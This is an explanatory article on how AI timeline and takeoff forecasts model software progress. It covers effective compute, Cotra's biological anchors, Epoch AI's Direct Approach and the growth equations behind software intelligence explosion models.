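# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent algorithmic progress

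## What a forecast has to assume about software progress

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will be able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, and how quickly the systems will improve after that. Many quantitative forecasts start from computing power. Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts the system's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the system performs well on a large body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters like this measure partly because it has a unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in its summary of an early compute-based forecast that "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit.

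Algorithms matter because they change what a given amount of compute can achieve. In 2014, for example, a group of networks built on a design called Seq2Seq took 465 teraflop/s-days to train to a certain score on English-to-French translation (one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day). Three years later, a network built on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat that score after about 8 teraflop/s-days. OpenAI, which published the comparison, estimates the reduction in compute at a factor of 61. Faster chips don't explain the reduction, because the comparison counts operations rather than hours or dollars.

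That factor is the software efficiency, S, which is how many times less compute a given capability needs than it needed with the algorithms of a reference year. S equals 1 in the reference year. For this translation task, with 2014 as the reference year, S had reached 61 by 2017. Most of the literature uses the term "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" because better training data also reduces the compute needed and may account for much of the gain.

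### Effective compute

Software efficiency and training compute combine into one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × S

Here C is the physical training compute and E is the compute needed to get the same result with the reference year's software. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with software ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. OpenAI compares this adjustment to the one economists make for inflation, since an operation in 2019 achieved more than an operation in 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency on image classification to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

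*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) writes physical compute as FLOP per dollar multiplied by the dollars spent on the largest run. Effective compute is then the product of hardware, spending and software. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add, so forecasters tend to work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. If each contributes a fifth of an OOM in a year, effective compute grows by three fifths of an OOM.

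Better software can make a model perform as if it had more parameters or more training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the rule that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word-pieces in the training data. If better software doubles the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

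The identity makes a strong assumption, that enough compute would have made up for the older software. Davidson explicitly supposes that some amount of compute, perhaps a very large one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. Hernandez and Brown describe where such reasoning becomes less useful. They guess that an older game-playing system might have needed a thousand or more times as much compute to match DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go. If the comparison goes back to brute-force search, the factor becomes astronomical and hardly means anything.

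S also varies by capability. At the pace Hernandez and Brown measured for image classification, the gain over three years would be less than fivefold, compared with the 61-fold gain in translation. A forecaster who uses a single rate of software progress has therefore chosen one capability, or an average over several, to represent the rest.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes training compute harder to account for. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT using about 3% as much training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation lets developers reproduce most of a model's capabilities with less compute, but it does not let them surpass the best model already trained, and most forecasts are about progress beyond that model.

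### Halving times, yearly factors and orders of magnitude

Researchers report the pace of software progress in several forms, which makes estimates from different papers look more or less similar than they are. The most common form is the halving time, which is how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed capability. If the halving time is h months, software efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, or about 3.6/h orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year.

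| Halving time | Yearly factor | OOMs a year | Years to gain one OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The 16-month row matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image classification, and the 8-month row matches the central estimate of Ho and colleagues for language models. Some papers give only the total reduction, which can be converted the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Over seven years, that is about 2.5x a year, or a halving time of roughly nine months.

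Cutting the assumed halving time in half squares the total gain in software efficiency over a given period. Over five years, a 16-month halving time raises efficiency about 13-fold, while an 8-month one raises it about 180-fold. Uncertainty in the halving time compounds in the same way. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months, which over a decade implies a gain of between 2.6 and 7.2 orders of magnitude.

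### From a growth rate to a date

A date follows from a compute requirement, a starting point and a growth rate. With the requirement and the starting point both in effective compute,

years to arrival = (OOMs between the starting point and the requirement) ÷ (OOMs a year from physical compute + OOMs a year from software)

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability requires 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute and that the largest training run at the start of 2026 uses 10²⁶, a gap of 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the physical compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1x a year, or 0.61 OOM. If that growth continues and software progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every 16 months, effective compute grows by 0.84 OOM a year and reaches the requirement in nine and a half years, in mid-2035. If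 the halving time is 8 months, effective compute grows by 1.06 OOMs a year and reaches the requirement in mid-2033.

The two-year gap is small given how rough the inputs are, but it assumes that physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If shortages of money, power or chips slow that growth to 0.2 OOM (about 1.6-fold) a year, the 16-month halving time gives late 2044 and the 8-month one gives spring 2038. The gap widens to more than six years because the date depends more on the software assumption when physical compute grows more slowly.

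Each OOM of error in the requirement also shifts the date, by one year divided by the growth rate in OOMs per year. That is a little under a year in the fastest of these four cases and more than two years in the slowest. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, lists two main uncertainties behind its date. One is how to measure algorithmic progress, which affects the growth rate. The other is how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can automate, which affects the requirement.

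Forecasters can easily mix up reference years. If a forecaster states the requirement in terms of 2021 software but enters the largest run of 2026 at its physical size, the forecast leaves out five years of software progress. At an 8-month halving time, that progress equals 2.3 OOMs, so the true gap is under 6 OOMs, not 8, and the predicted date is about two years too late even at the fastest growth rate above.

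### Timelines and takeoff

The calculation so far describes a timeline model, which estimates when a stated capability arrives. A takeoff model estimates how fast progress runs afterwards, once AI can do much of the work, particularly the work of improving AI. Authors measure takeoff between different points, so two forecasters can agree on every date and still report different takeoff speeds. Davidson measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as Davidson notes, measures it from human-level AI to AI that far exceeds that level.

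AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats timelines and takeoff as separate questions, with separate literatures, but answers both with one model. This is reasonable because the same arithmetic applies to both. Davidson describes takeoff time as roughly a distance in effective compute divided by the average speed of crossing it. But the speed changes during takeoff as AI systems do more and more of the research, so a rate estimated from years when people did nearly all of it may no longer apply.

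Software also contributes more of the progress at that stage. Hardware research and chip production have longer lead times than software research, as AI Futures Project observes, so in a takeoff that lasts months most of the gain has to come from S. In the limiting case, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software faster and faster without any additional compute. With C constant, effective compute can grow only as fast as software efficiency does. Extrapolating the past software trend may be enough for a timeline model, but in a takeoff model it would build in the result the model is meant to predict.

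Software research also reduces the compute needed to run trained models, an effect that the identity E = C × S leaves out. The same chips can then run more copies of an AI researcher. Some takeoff models represent this effect separately.

### What separates one model from another

The published models fall into two main families. In a fixed-trend model, software efficiency grows with calendar time at a rate the forecaster sets in advance, usually from past data. In a research-driven model, software efficiency grows through research, so its growth speeds up or slows down with the number of people, the AI labour and the compute for experiments devoted to that research. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known example of a fixed-trend model. Davidson's model and most of its successors are research-driven.

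Past data hardly distinguish the two families, because research effort rose throughout the period the data cover. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think it likely that this growth was important in keeping efficiency on trend. They also cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of transistors on computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI software is similar, a forecast based on a fixed trend implicitly assumes that research effort will keep growing as it has. The two families give different forecasts if that assumption fails, whether because hiring levels off or because AI systems add a great deal of labour at once.

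In either family, the forecaster has to decide whether software efficiency has a ceiling, meaning a maximum total gain. A ceiling may never be reached in a short forecast, but it can determine the result of a long one. If the gap is again 8 OOMs, physical compute grows by 0.2 OOM a year, and software halves its compute needs every 8 months, the gap closes in about 12 years without a ceiling. If software can supply only 2 OOMs in total, physical compute has to supply the other 6, which takes 30 years.

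Research-driven models also need a number for how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Doubling the research staff may not double the pace of discovery, because people get in each other's way, wait for the same chips to test their ideas, and may have already found the easy improvements. But if the return to extra effort is large enough, AI systems doing the research could sustain accelerating progress by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues stress that fully automating research does not settle whether this happens. Growth equations like those economists use for innovation express the question in terms of returns that can be measured.

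A forecast also depends on whether an improvement saves the same factor of compute at every scale. On Epoch AI's graph of capability against training compute, an improvement may shift the whole line sideways, so that S is a single number, or change the slope, so that S depends on C. The gain can shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) reports that the fastest new training procedures beat the standard one by 1.4x on models with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 1.1x at 1.2 billion. The gain can also grow with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design appears to do. An improvement of this kind becomes more valuable each time developers do a larger training run, even without any new discovery, and a statistician who looks only at dates will record this as software progress. A forecaster who then extends the measured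 trend while holding compute fixed is counting on gains that only larger training runs would have produced.

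## Biological anchors and the Direct Approach, where progress is a fixed trend

In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could first afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, reduced that figure each year to account for algorithmic progress, and compared the result with the compute a developer could buy.

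### Six estimates of the requirement

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Under her lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. Under her evolution anchor, it takes about as much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. A genome anchor and three neural network anchors fall between these two. The genome anchor assigns the model about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors.

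For the neural network anchors Cotra uses the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra puts it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K and α convert it into an amount of training data. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one subjective second to several years plausible, so she splits the neural network anchors into short, medium and long horizons.

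She also gave each anchor its own halving time and its own ceiling on algorithmic progress:

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Ceiling (OOMs) | Years to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 2 | 23 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 3 | 20 |
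| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Epoch AI lists the weights in its summary of the report, and they add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The last column uses simple arithmetic to show how long each trend could run at full speed before it reached its ceiling.

Cotra uses separate algorithmic progress settings for the anchors because an anchor with a low compute requirement already assumes very efficient learning, so further improvement should be harder and more limited (quoted in Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's forecasts with other people's). The lifetime anchor therefore has the slowest progress and one of the two lowest ceilings.

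In the notation of effective compute, the forecast for a year t amounts to

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[Cᵢ ≤ A(t) × Sᵢ(t)]

where wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Cᵢ its requirement with 2020 algorithms (a probability distribution, of which the table gives the median), Sᵢ(t) its software efficiency and A(t) the physical compute a developer can afford. For A(t), Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years or so and levels off after a total fall of 6 OOMs. She had the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, with the cost then doubling every two years until it approaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. The result was a 10% chance of affordable TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

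### Where the halving times came from

Scott Alexander reprints Cotra's explanation of her software forecast in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra begins the explanation by warning that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any of the model's other three main components. She had also described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report.

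Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classification. They trained six open-source classifiers from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it matched AlexNet's 2012 performance. The most recent, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the six results together give the 16-month halving time. Hernandez and Brown also showed a similar trend in an older field, optimisation. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months.

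The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She chose not to examine it closely because most of it predates the boom in deep learning and its results are hard to convert into compute saved on a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the project, who thought Grace's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

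Cotra then assumed a slower rate for a transformative model. She argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image classification, but nobody could yet do that for a transformative model, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Her halving times of 2 to 3.5 years are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the 16 months in her main source. She gave no formula for the adjustment, and expected that many readers would want to change it and that some would adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

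### How much the slow rate mattered

With a halving time of 2.5 years, near the middle of Cotra's range, algorithmic efficiency improves by about 1.3x a year. Over 15 years, that makes six halvings, or 1.8 OOMs. At 3x a year, the same 15 years give 7.2 OOMs.

Alexander considers this the main reason the report's median now looks some twenty years too late. He takes his figures from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's later model, which assumed a similar rate of algorithmic progress. According to the review, the measured rate was 3x a year. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap, and longer training runs, which neither forecaster modelled, account for much of the rest.

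Cotra's adjustment accounts for the smaller part of the error. Using the 16-month halving time unchanged would have given her 1.7x a year, which closes less than a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x. The rest of the error came from her source. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found the easy gains, while progress at the frontier still had a lot of room. Cotra had expected the opposite, that a well-defined narrow task would improve faster than a general one. The 3x figure is also uncertain. In the conference version of their paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time in language models, and the slow end is close to Cotra's two years.

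The evidence is less favourable to Alexander on whether a better rate would have corrected the forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, and 89 experts answered questions that included some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, which moved the median date from 2050 to around 2090. Most of the change came from slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of compute, which the superforecasters expected to halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about software, expecting the compute needed for a task to halve every 1.6 years, but their forecast covered only image classification. Hadshar then lengthened that halving time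 to allow for a more general task, as Cotra had done, and the results barely changed.

The ceilings may explain part of this. At 3x a year, software efficiency passes 2 OOMs in a little over four years and 5 OOMs in ten and a half, so the 7.2 OOMs above are more than any of Cotra's anchors allows. The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. If a developer spends $1 billion on a run in 2025 at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the value in Cotra's 2022 revision, that anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in late 2039, given her growth rates for price and spending and a two-year halving time that starts in 2020. If software instead improves 3x a year but stops at the ceiling of 3 OOMs, the date is mid-2039, only a few months earlier. Without the ceiling, it is the beginning of 2031.

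This is a rough calculation for one anchor, and it assumes that the trend continues at full speed and then stops abruptly. But it suggests that Cotra's model needed both a faster rate of software progress and a much higher ceiling on it. Alexander discusses only the rate. He supports his claim with Crox's rerun, which gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030, but Crox reran Davidson's model, not Cotra's.

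In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. The main updates she listed did not include a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, but some concerned hardware. Her 2020 forecast used a chip that was about to be replaced by one with two to three times the performance per dollar. It also ignored discounts that make chips another two to three times cheaper for large companies, and assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, when they had since reached about half. Together these corrections make compute 6 to 14 times cheaper, or about 1 OOM. In the example above, 1 OOM moves the date by two or three years, so most of the ten-year shift must have come from her other changes.

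The requirement itself spans 13 OOMs, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. Alexander argues that this mattered little because the high and low anchors cancel out. He writes that the estimates barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Hadshar, however, warns that the model is very sensitive to the distribution of requirements. Both can be right, because removing anchors from both ends leaves the middle of the distribution where it was, while moving the whole distribution down by 3 OOMs would bring the date forward by years.

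### Three objections

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it uses fixed single values for the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress, where he wanted distributions that change over time. Cotra had partly anticipated this criticism by publishing conservative and aggressive spreadsheets alongside her best guess and letting readers change the settings. Alexander accepts that this was a sensitivity analysis in spirit, but notes that her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He thinks distributions might have shown how much depended on the software rate. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, had also predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra.

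The blogger Nostalgebraist complained more generally that an elaborate model can depend on one or two parameters that its author has only guessed. His main example was Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He argued that if it continues indefinitely, any compute requirement eventually becomes affordable, so the anchors matter little. Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, and that the model is useful for turning it into a date. He also points out that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. But he accepts the general complaint. Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing that the software forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and Alexander thinks software progress turned out to be the parameter that mattered.

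Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether because he expected a paradigm change that no steady halving time could represent. In an earlier post, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander restates Yudkowsky's argument as a test on the past. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since the years before deep learning, then the older techniques with 50 times the compute should be able to do anything deep learning could do in 2021. Yudkowsky clearly thinks they could not. Alexander interprets Cotra's model as covering ordinary algorithmic progress but not paradigm shifts.

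Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model probably gave too low a probability to TAI over the longer run, because by then researchers would likely have found paths that don't depend on scaling up 2020 algorithms. Some critics drew the opposite conclusion, that the forecast is too early because TAI still needs breakthroughs. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Forecasting transformative AI* that for this to be right, the breakthroughs would have to be beyond what researchers can manage in several decades, even as talent and money flow into the field.

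Alexander writes that by 2026 the shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened and the scaling laws had mostly held. He counts one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began having models use more compute while answering, but he thinks it was too small to explain the error in Cotra's model. Yudkowsky's conclusion that timelines should be shorter than Cotra's has held up better than his expectation of a shift. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would invent a replacement before the 2050s, and quick success now looks likely.

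### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast with the same structure but no biology. Its Direct Approach model takes the compute requirement from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. As the error falls, the model's text becomes harder to tell apart from a human expert's, so a judge needs to read more of it to be sure. Epoch AI estimates the compute at which a judge would need to read about as much text as a scientific paper contains, reasoning that a system that can write such papers could probably do the research.

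This gives an upper bound, since there may be cheaper ways to automate research than to imitate researchers word by word. Epoch AI therefore moves the requirement towards 10²⁵ FLOP, at five sevenths of its original distance in OOMs. A draw of 10³² FLOP, for example, becomes 10³⁰. The model then runs many simulations, each with its own draw for every input, and counts TAI as achievable in the first year when

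A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

Here A is software efficiency, I is investment in the largest training run, F is compute per dollar, and T is the requirement. Using distributions for the software inputs partly addresses Hobbhahn's objection, but each simulation still keeps one underlying growth rate throughout.

Three parameters determine A. The baseline rate, from a study of computer vision by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), is 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. This is a halving time of nine months, compared with the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found in the same field. A transfer multiplier allows for progress being faster or slower in potentially transformative models than in vision. Epoch AI set the multiplier by polling its staff, and its specification of the model implies a median of about 0.66. This is very close to the mildest of Cotra's adjustments, which lengthened the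 halving time from 16 months to two years. The resulting central rate is about 0.27 OOM a year, or 1.8x.

The third parameter is a ceiling, L, also from a staff poll, with a median of about 5.2 OOMs and an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12. It enters through the equation

A(t) = L × (1 − exp(−v(t) ÷ L))

where v(t) is what the trend alone would give. While v is a tenth of the ceiling, the loss is only about 5%. When v equals the ceiling, A is 37% below it, and from there growth dies away. The ceiling thus has almost no effect until the last OOM.

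With default settings, the median arrival year is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. The probability of TAI is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. On the central path, software has gained less than 2 OOMs by 2029, far below the median ceiling, so the ceiling can hardly affect the median date. It matters more in simulations where the requirement is high or the ceiling is low. In those simulations, software reaches its ceiling early, and because spending is also capped at a maximum share of world output, the date can slip by decades.

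The rate has a much larger effect on the median. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with an earlier version of the model, whose median was 2036. The superforecasters' inputs moved it to 2065 and the experts' to 2052. Growth in spending had the largest effect, followed closely by the rate of algorithmic progress. The superforecasters put that rate at 0.09 to 0.2 OOM a year, which was pessimistic compared with Epoch AI's estimate, although the same tournament answers were optimistic compared with Cotra's halving times. Some forecasters argued that developers cared more about building very large models than about efficiency, or that very high growth rates tend to fall back. The superforecasters would probably not have accepted the model anyway. With their inputs it gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but the median superforecaster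 gave 3.75% in a survey at the end of the tournament.

Epoch AI has changed the inputs several times. It first took the baseline rate from a staff poll, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. It then switched to the vision data, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.65, which it raised to the present one in October 2023. In the same update, it raised the model's growth rate for spending. The published specification still centres the baseline on 0.55, the midpoint of the poll's interval, so anyone who rebuilds the model from it will get faster software progress than the accompanying text describes.

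Epoch AI presents the output as the result of well-informed extrapolation, not as its own overall view. It adds that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of especially long timelines compared with models that represent the economic processes behind the trends.

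## The growth equations that link research effort to software progress

The research-driven models that followed biological anchors take their equation for software progress from economics. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the wider economy, both use a semi-endogenous growth model to convert research inputs into software efficiency.

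The economist Charles Jones introduced semi-endogenous growth models. Earlier theories implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, but Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts them, because the number of researchers had risen a great deal and their growth rates had not. In his model, growth is still endogenous, meaning that it is produced inside the model, by research. It is called "semi-endogenous" because the long-run rate depends on quantities that the model takes as given, such as population growth.

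### The law of motion

Applied to software, Jones's law is

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency and dS/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research effort, the combined input from human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. The difficulty exponent, β, expresses how quickly further gains become harder as S rises. A constant for the productivity of research disappears into the units of R. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

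g_S = R × S^(−β)

If R doubles, software efficiency grows twice as fast. If S doubles while R stays the same, the growth rate is divided by 2^β, so it falls by half when β is 1 and by about 30% when β is 0.5. Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that past discoveries still help researchers when β is between 0 and 1. The same research effort produces larger absolute gains as S rises, but not large enough to keep percentage growth constant. When β is above 1, absolute gains also become harder.

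Growth can stay constant only if R rises exactly as fast as S^β. Since S^β grows at β times the rate of S, this requires g_R = β × g_S, or

g_S = g_R / β

Steady exponential progress therefore takes exponentially growing research effort. Economists use the same relation to estimate β. For Moore's law, Jones converts the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found to roughly 6% a year. He divides that by the growth in transistor density, about 35% a year, to get a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole he gives a value of about 3, so each percentage gain in general productivity raises the research effort needed for the next one by much more than the same gain in chip density does.

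### What extra research buys

If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency triples, β is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. The calculation uses logarithms of the yearly factors because growth rates compound. If developers then permanently double their research effort on top of the yearly doubling, the growth rate of efficiency immediately doubles, to a pace that would multiply efficiency ninefold in a year. But each gain makes the next one harder, and R no longer grows fast enough relative to S to offset this, so growth slows. By the formula in Jones's review, half of the extra growth has disappeared after about seven months. Efficiency eventually goes back to tripling every year, from a level three times as high as it would otherwise have been.

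That threefold gain is one year's progress. Doubling research effort today raises it to the level it would have reached a year later, so software can get at most a year ahead. In this model, a permanent doubling of research effort brings an arrival date forward by at most the time that effort would otherwise have taken to double.

When research effort is constant, a fixed exponential trend and a model with β = 0 both give steady exponential growth. Adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate in the β = 0 model but has no effect on the fixed trend. In computer chips, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor density hardly changed. If β had been zero, that growth rate would also have risen 18-fold.

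The case where research effort stops growing matters more for timelines. On a fixed trend where efficiency triples every year, it grows 243-fold in five years regardless of research effort. If β is 0.63 and effort stays at its present level, efficiency grows only about 11-fold over the same period. It keeps rising, but as a power of time rather than exponentially.

### The parallel penalty

Jones's law represents the losses from duplicated work and coordination with an exponent on research effort, the parallel penalty λ:

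dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

With λ = 1 there is no loss. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the pace. The steady growth rate becomes

g_S = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

where r is the returns to software R&D. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

The penalty need not apply to researchers who think faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the effect of replacing human researchers with AI. It applies λ to the extra AI systems working side by side but not to their extra speed.

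A constant λ also implies that each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. The economist Phil Trammell doubts this for automated research. He argues in a 2026 piece, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that limits on dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

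### When AI does the research

So far research effort has come from outside the equation. Once AI does all the research, software progress itself supplies more effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case. Developers have a fixed stock of compute, and AI labour equals that compute multiplied by software efficiency, since twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With R proportional to S, the law becomes

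dS/dt = k × S^(1+λ−β), or g_S = k × S^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates only if

r = λ/β > 1

Each time S doubles, research effort doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^λ, but further improvements become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.63, each doubling takes 23% less time than the last. With λ = 1 and β = 1.2, each takes 15% more. In the second case, automation still raises efficiency a lot, and progress may speed up suddenly when AI labour first becomes plentiful, but it then slows down.

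When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and S reaches infinity on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the date as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. He also shows that the infinity comes partly from the choice of equation. If growth in S depends on a power of S, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. If dS/dt is instead proportional to S × log S, growth accelerates indefinitely but S always stays finite.

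Ord's physical objection is that growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the generation time approaches zero. The generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If a developer needs at least a month to train and deploy each new system, progress could still be very fast, but it could not approach infinity in finite time as it does in the simple equation.

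The feedback loop depends on S measuring reductions in the compute needed to run AI, but much of the evidence concerns the compute needed to train it. METR assumes in its model that training and running become more efficient at the same rate. Epoch AI warns that its estimates mix different measures, so a measured r above 1 does not always mean what it does in the equation.

### Reading r from the measured rate

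On a steady path, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Setting λ = 1 simplifies the calculation, because β is then 1/r. If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency triples, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, r is about 2.6. A different λ changes the inferred β but not r.

The measured rate therefore affects a takeoff forecast in two ways, because a faster rate means both a higher starting speed and stronger acceleration. On a fixed trend, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency takes 8.4 years at 3x a year and 5.1 years at 6x. If AI instead takes over all research and at first supplies the same effort that people had, with compute fixed and λ = 1, the same gain takes about 2.4 years at 3x, where r is 1.6, and about 11 months at 6x, where r is 2.6. Moving from 3x to 6x thus shortens the time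 by about 40% on the trend and by more than 60% in the takeoff.

An error in the growth of research input matters just as much. If efficiency and research input both tripled every year, r would be 1, and automated research would produce exponential growth at a constant rate.

### Combining labour with experiment compute

The derivation above treats AI labour as the only input to research. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion that compute does not grow. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if experiments matter a great deal and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need. The effect on a forecast depends on how the model combines labour and compute.

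Many modellers use the Cobb-Douglas form, named after the two researchers who introduced it:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is labour, C is experiment compute, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour with the same compute gives ten times the research effort. Adding labour can raise research effort without limit, but always less than proportionally.

The alternative is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

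R = [α × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The function becomes Cobb-Douglas at σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. They are substitutes when σ is above 1.

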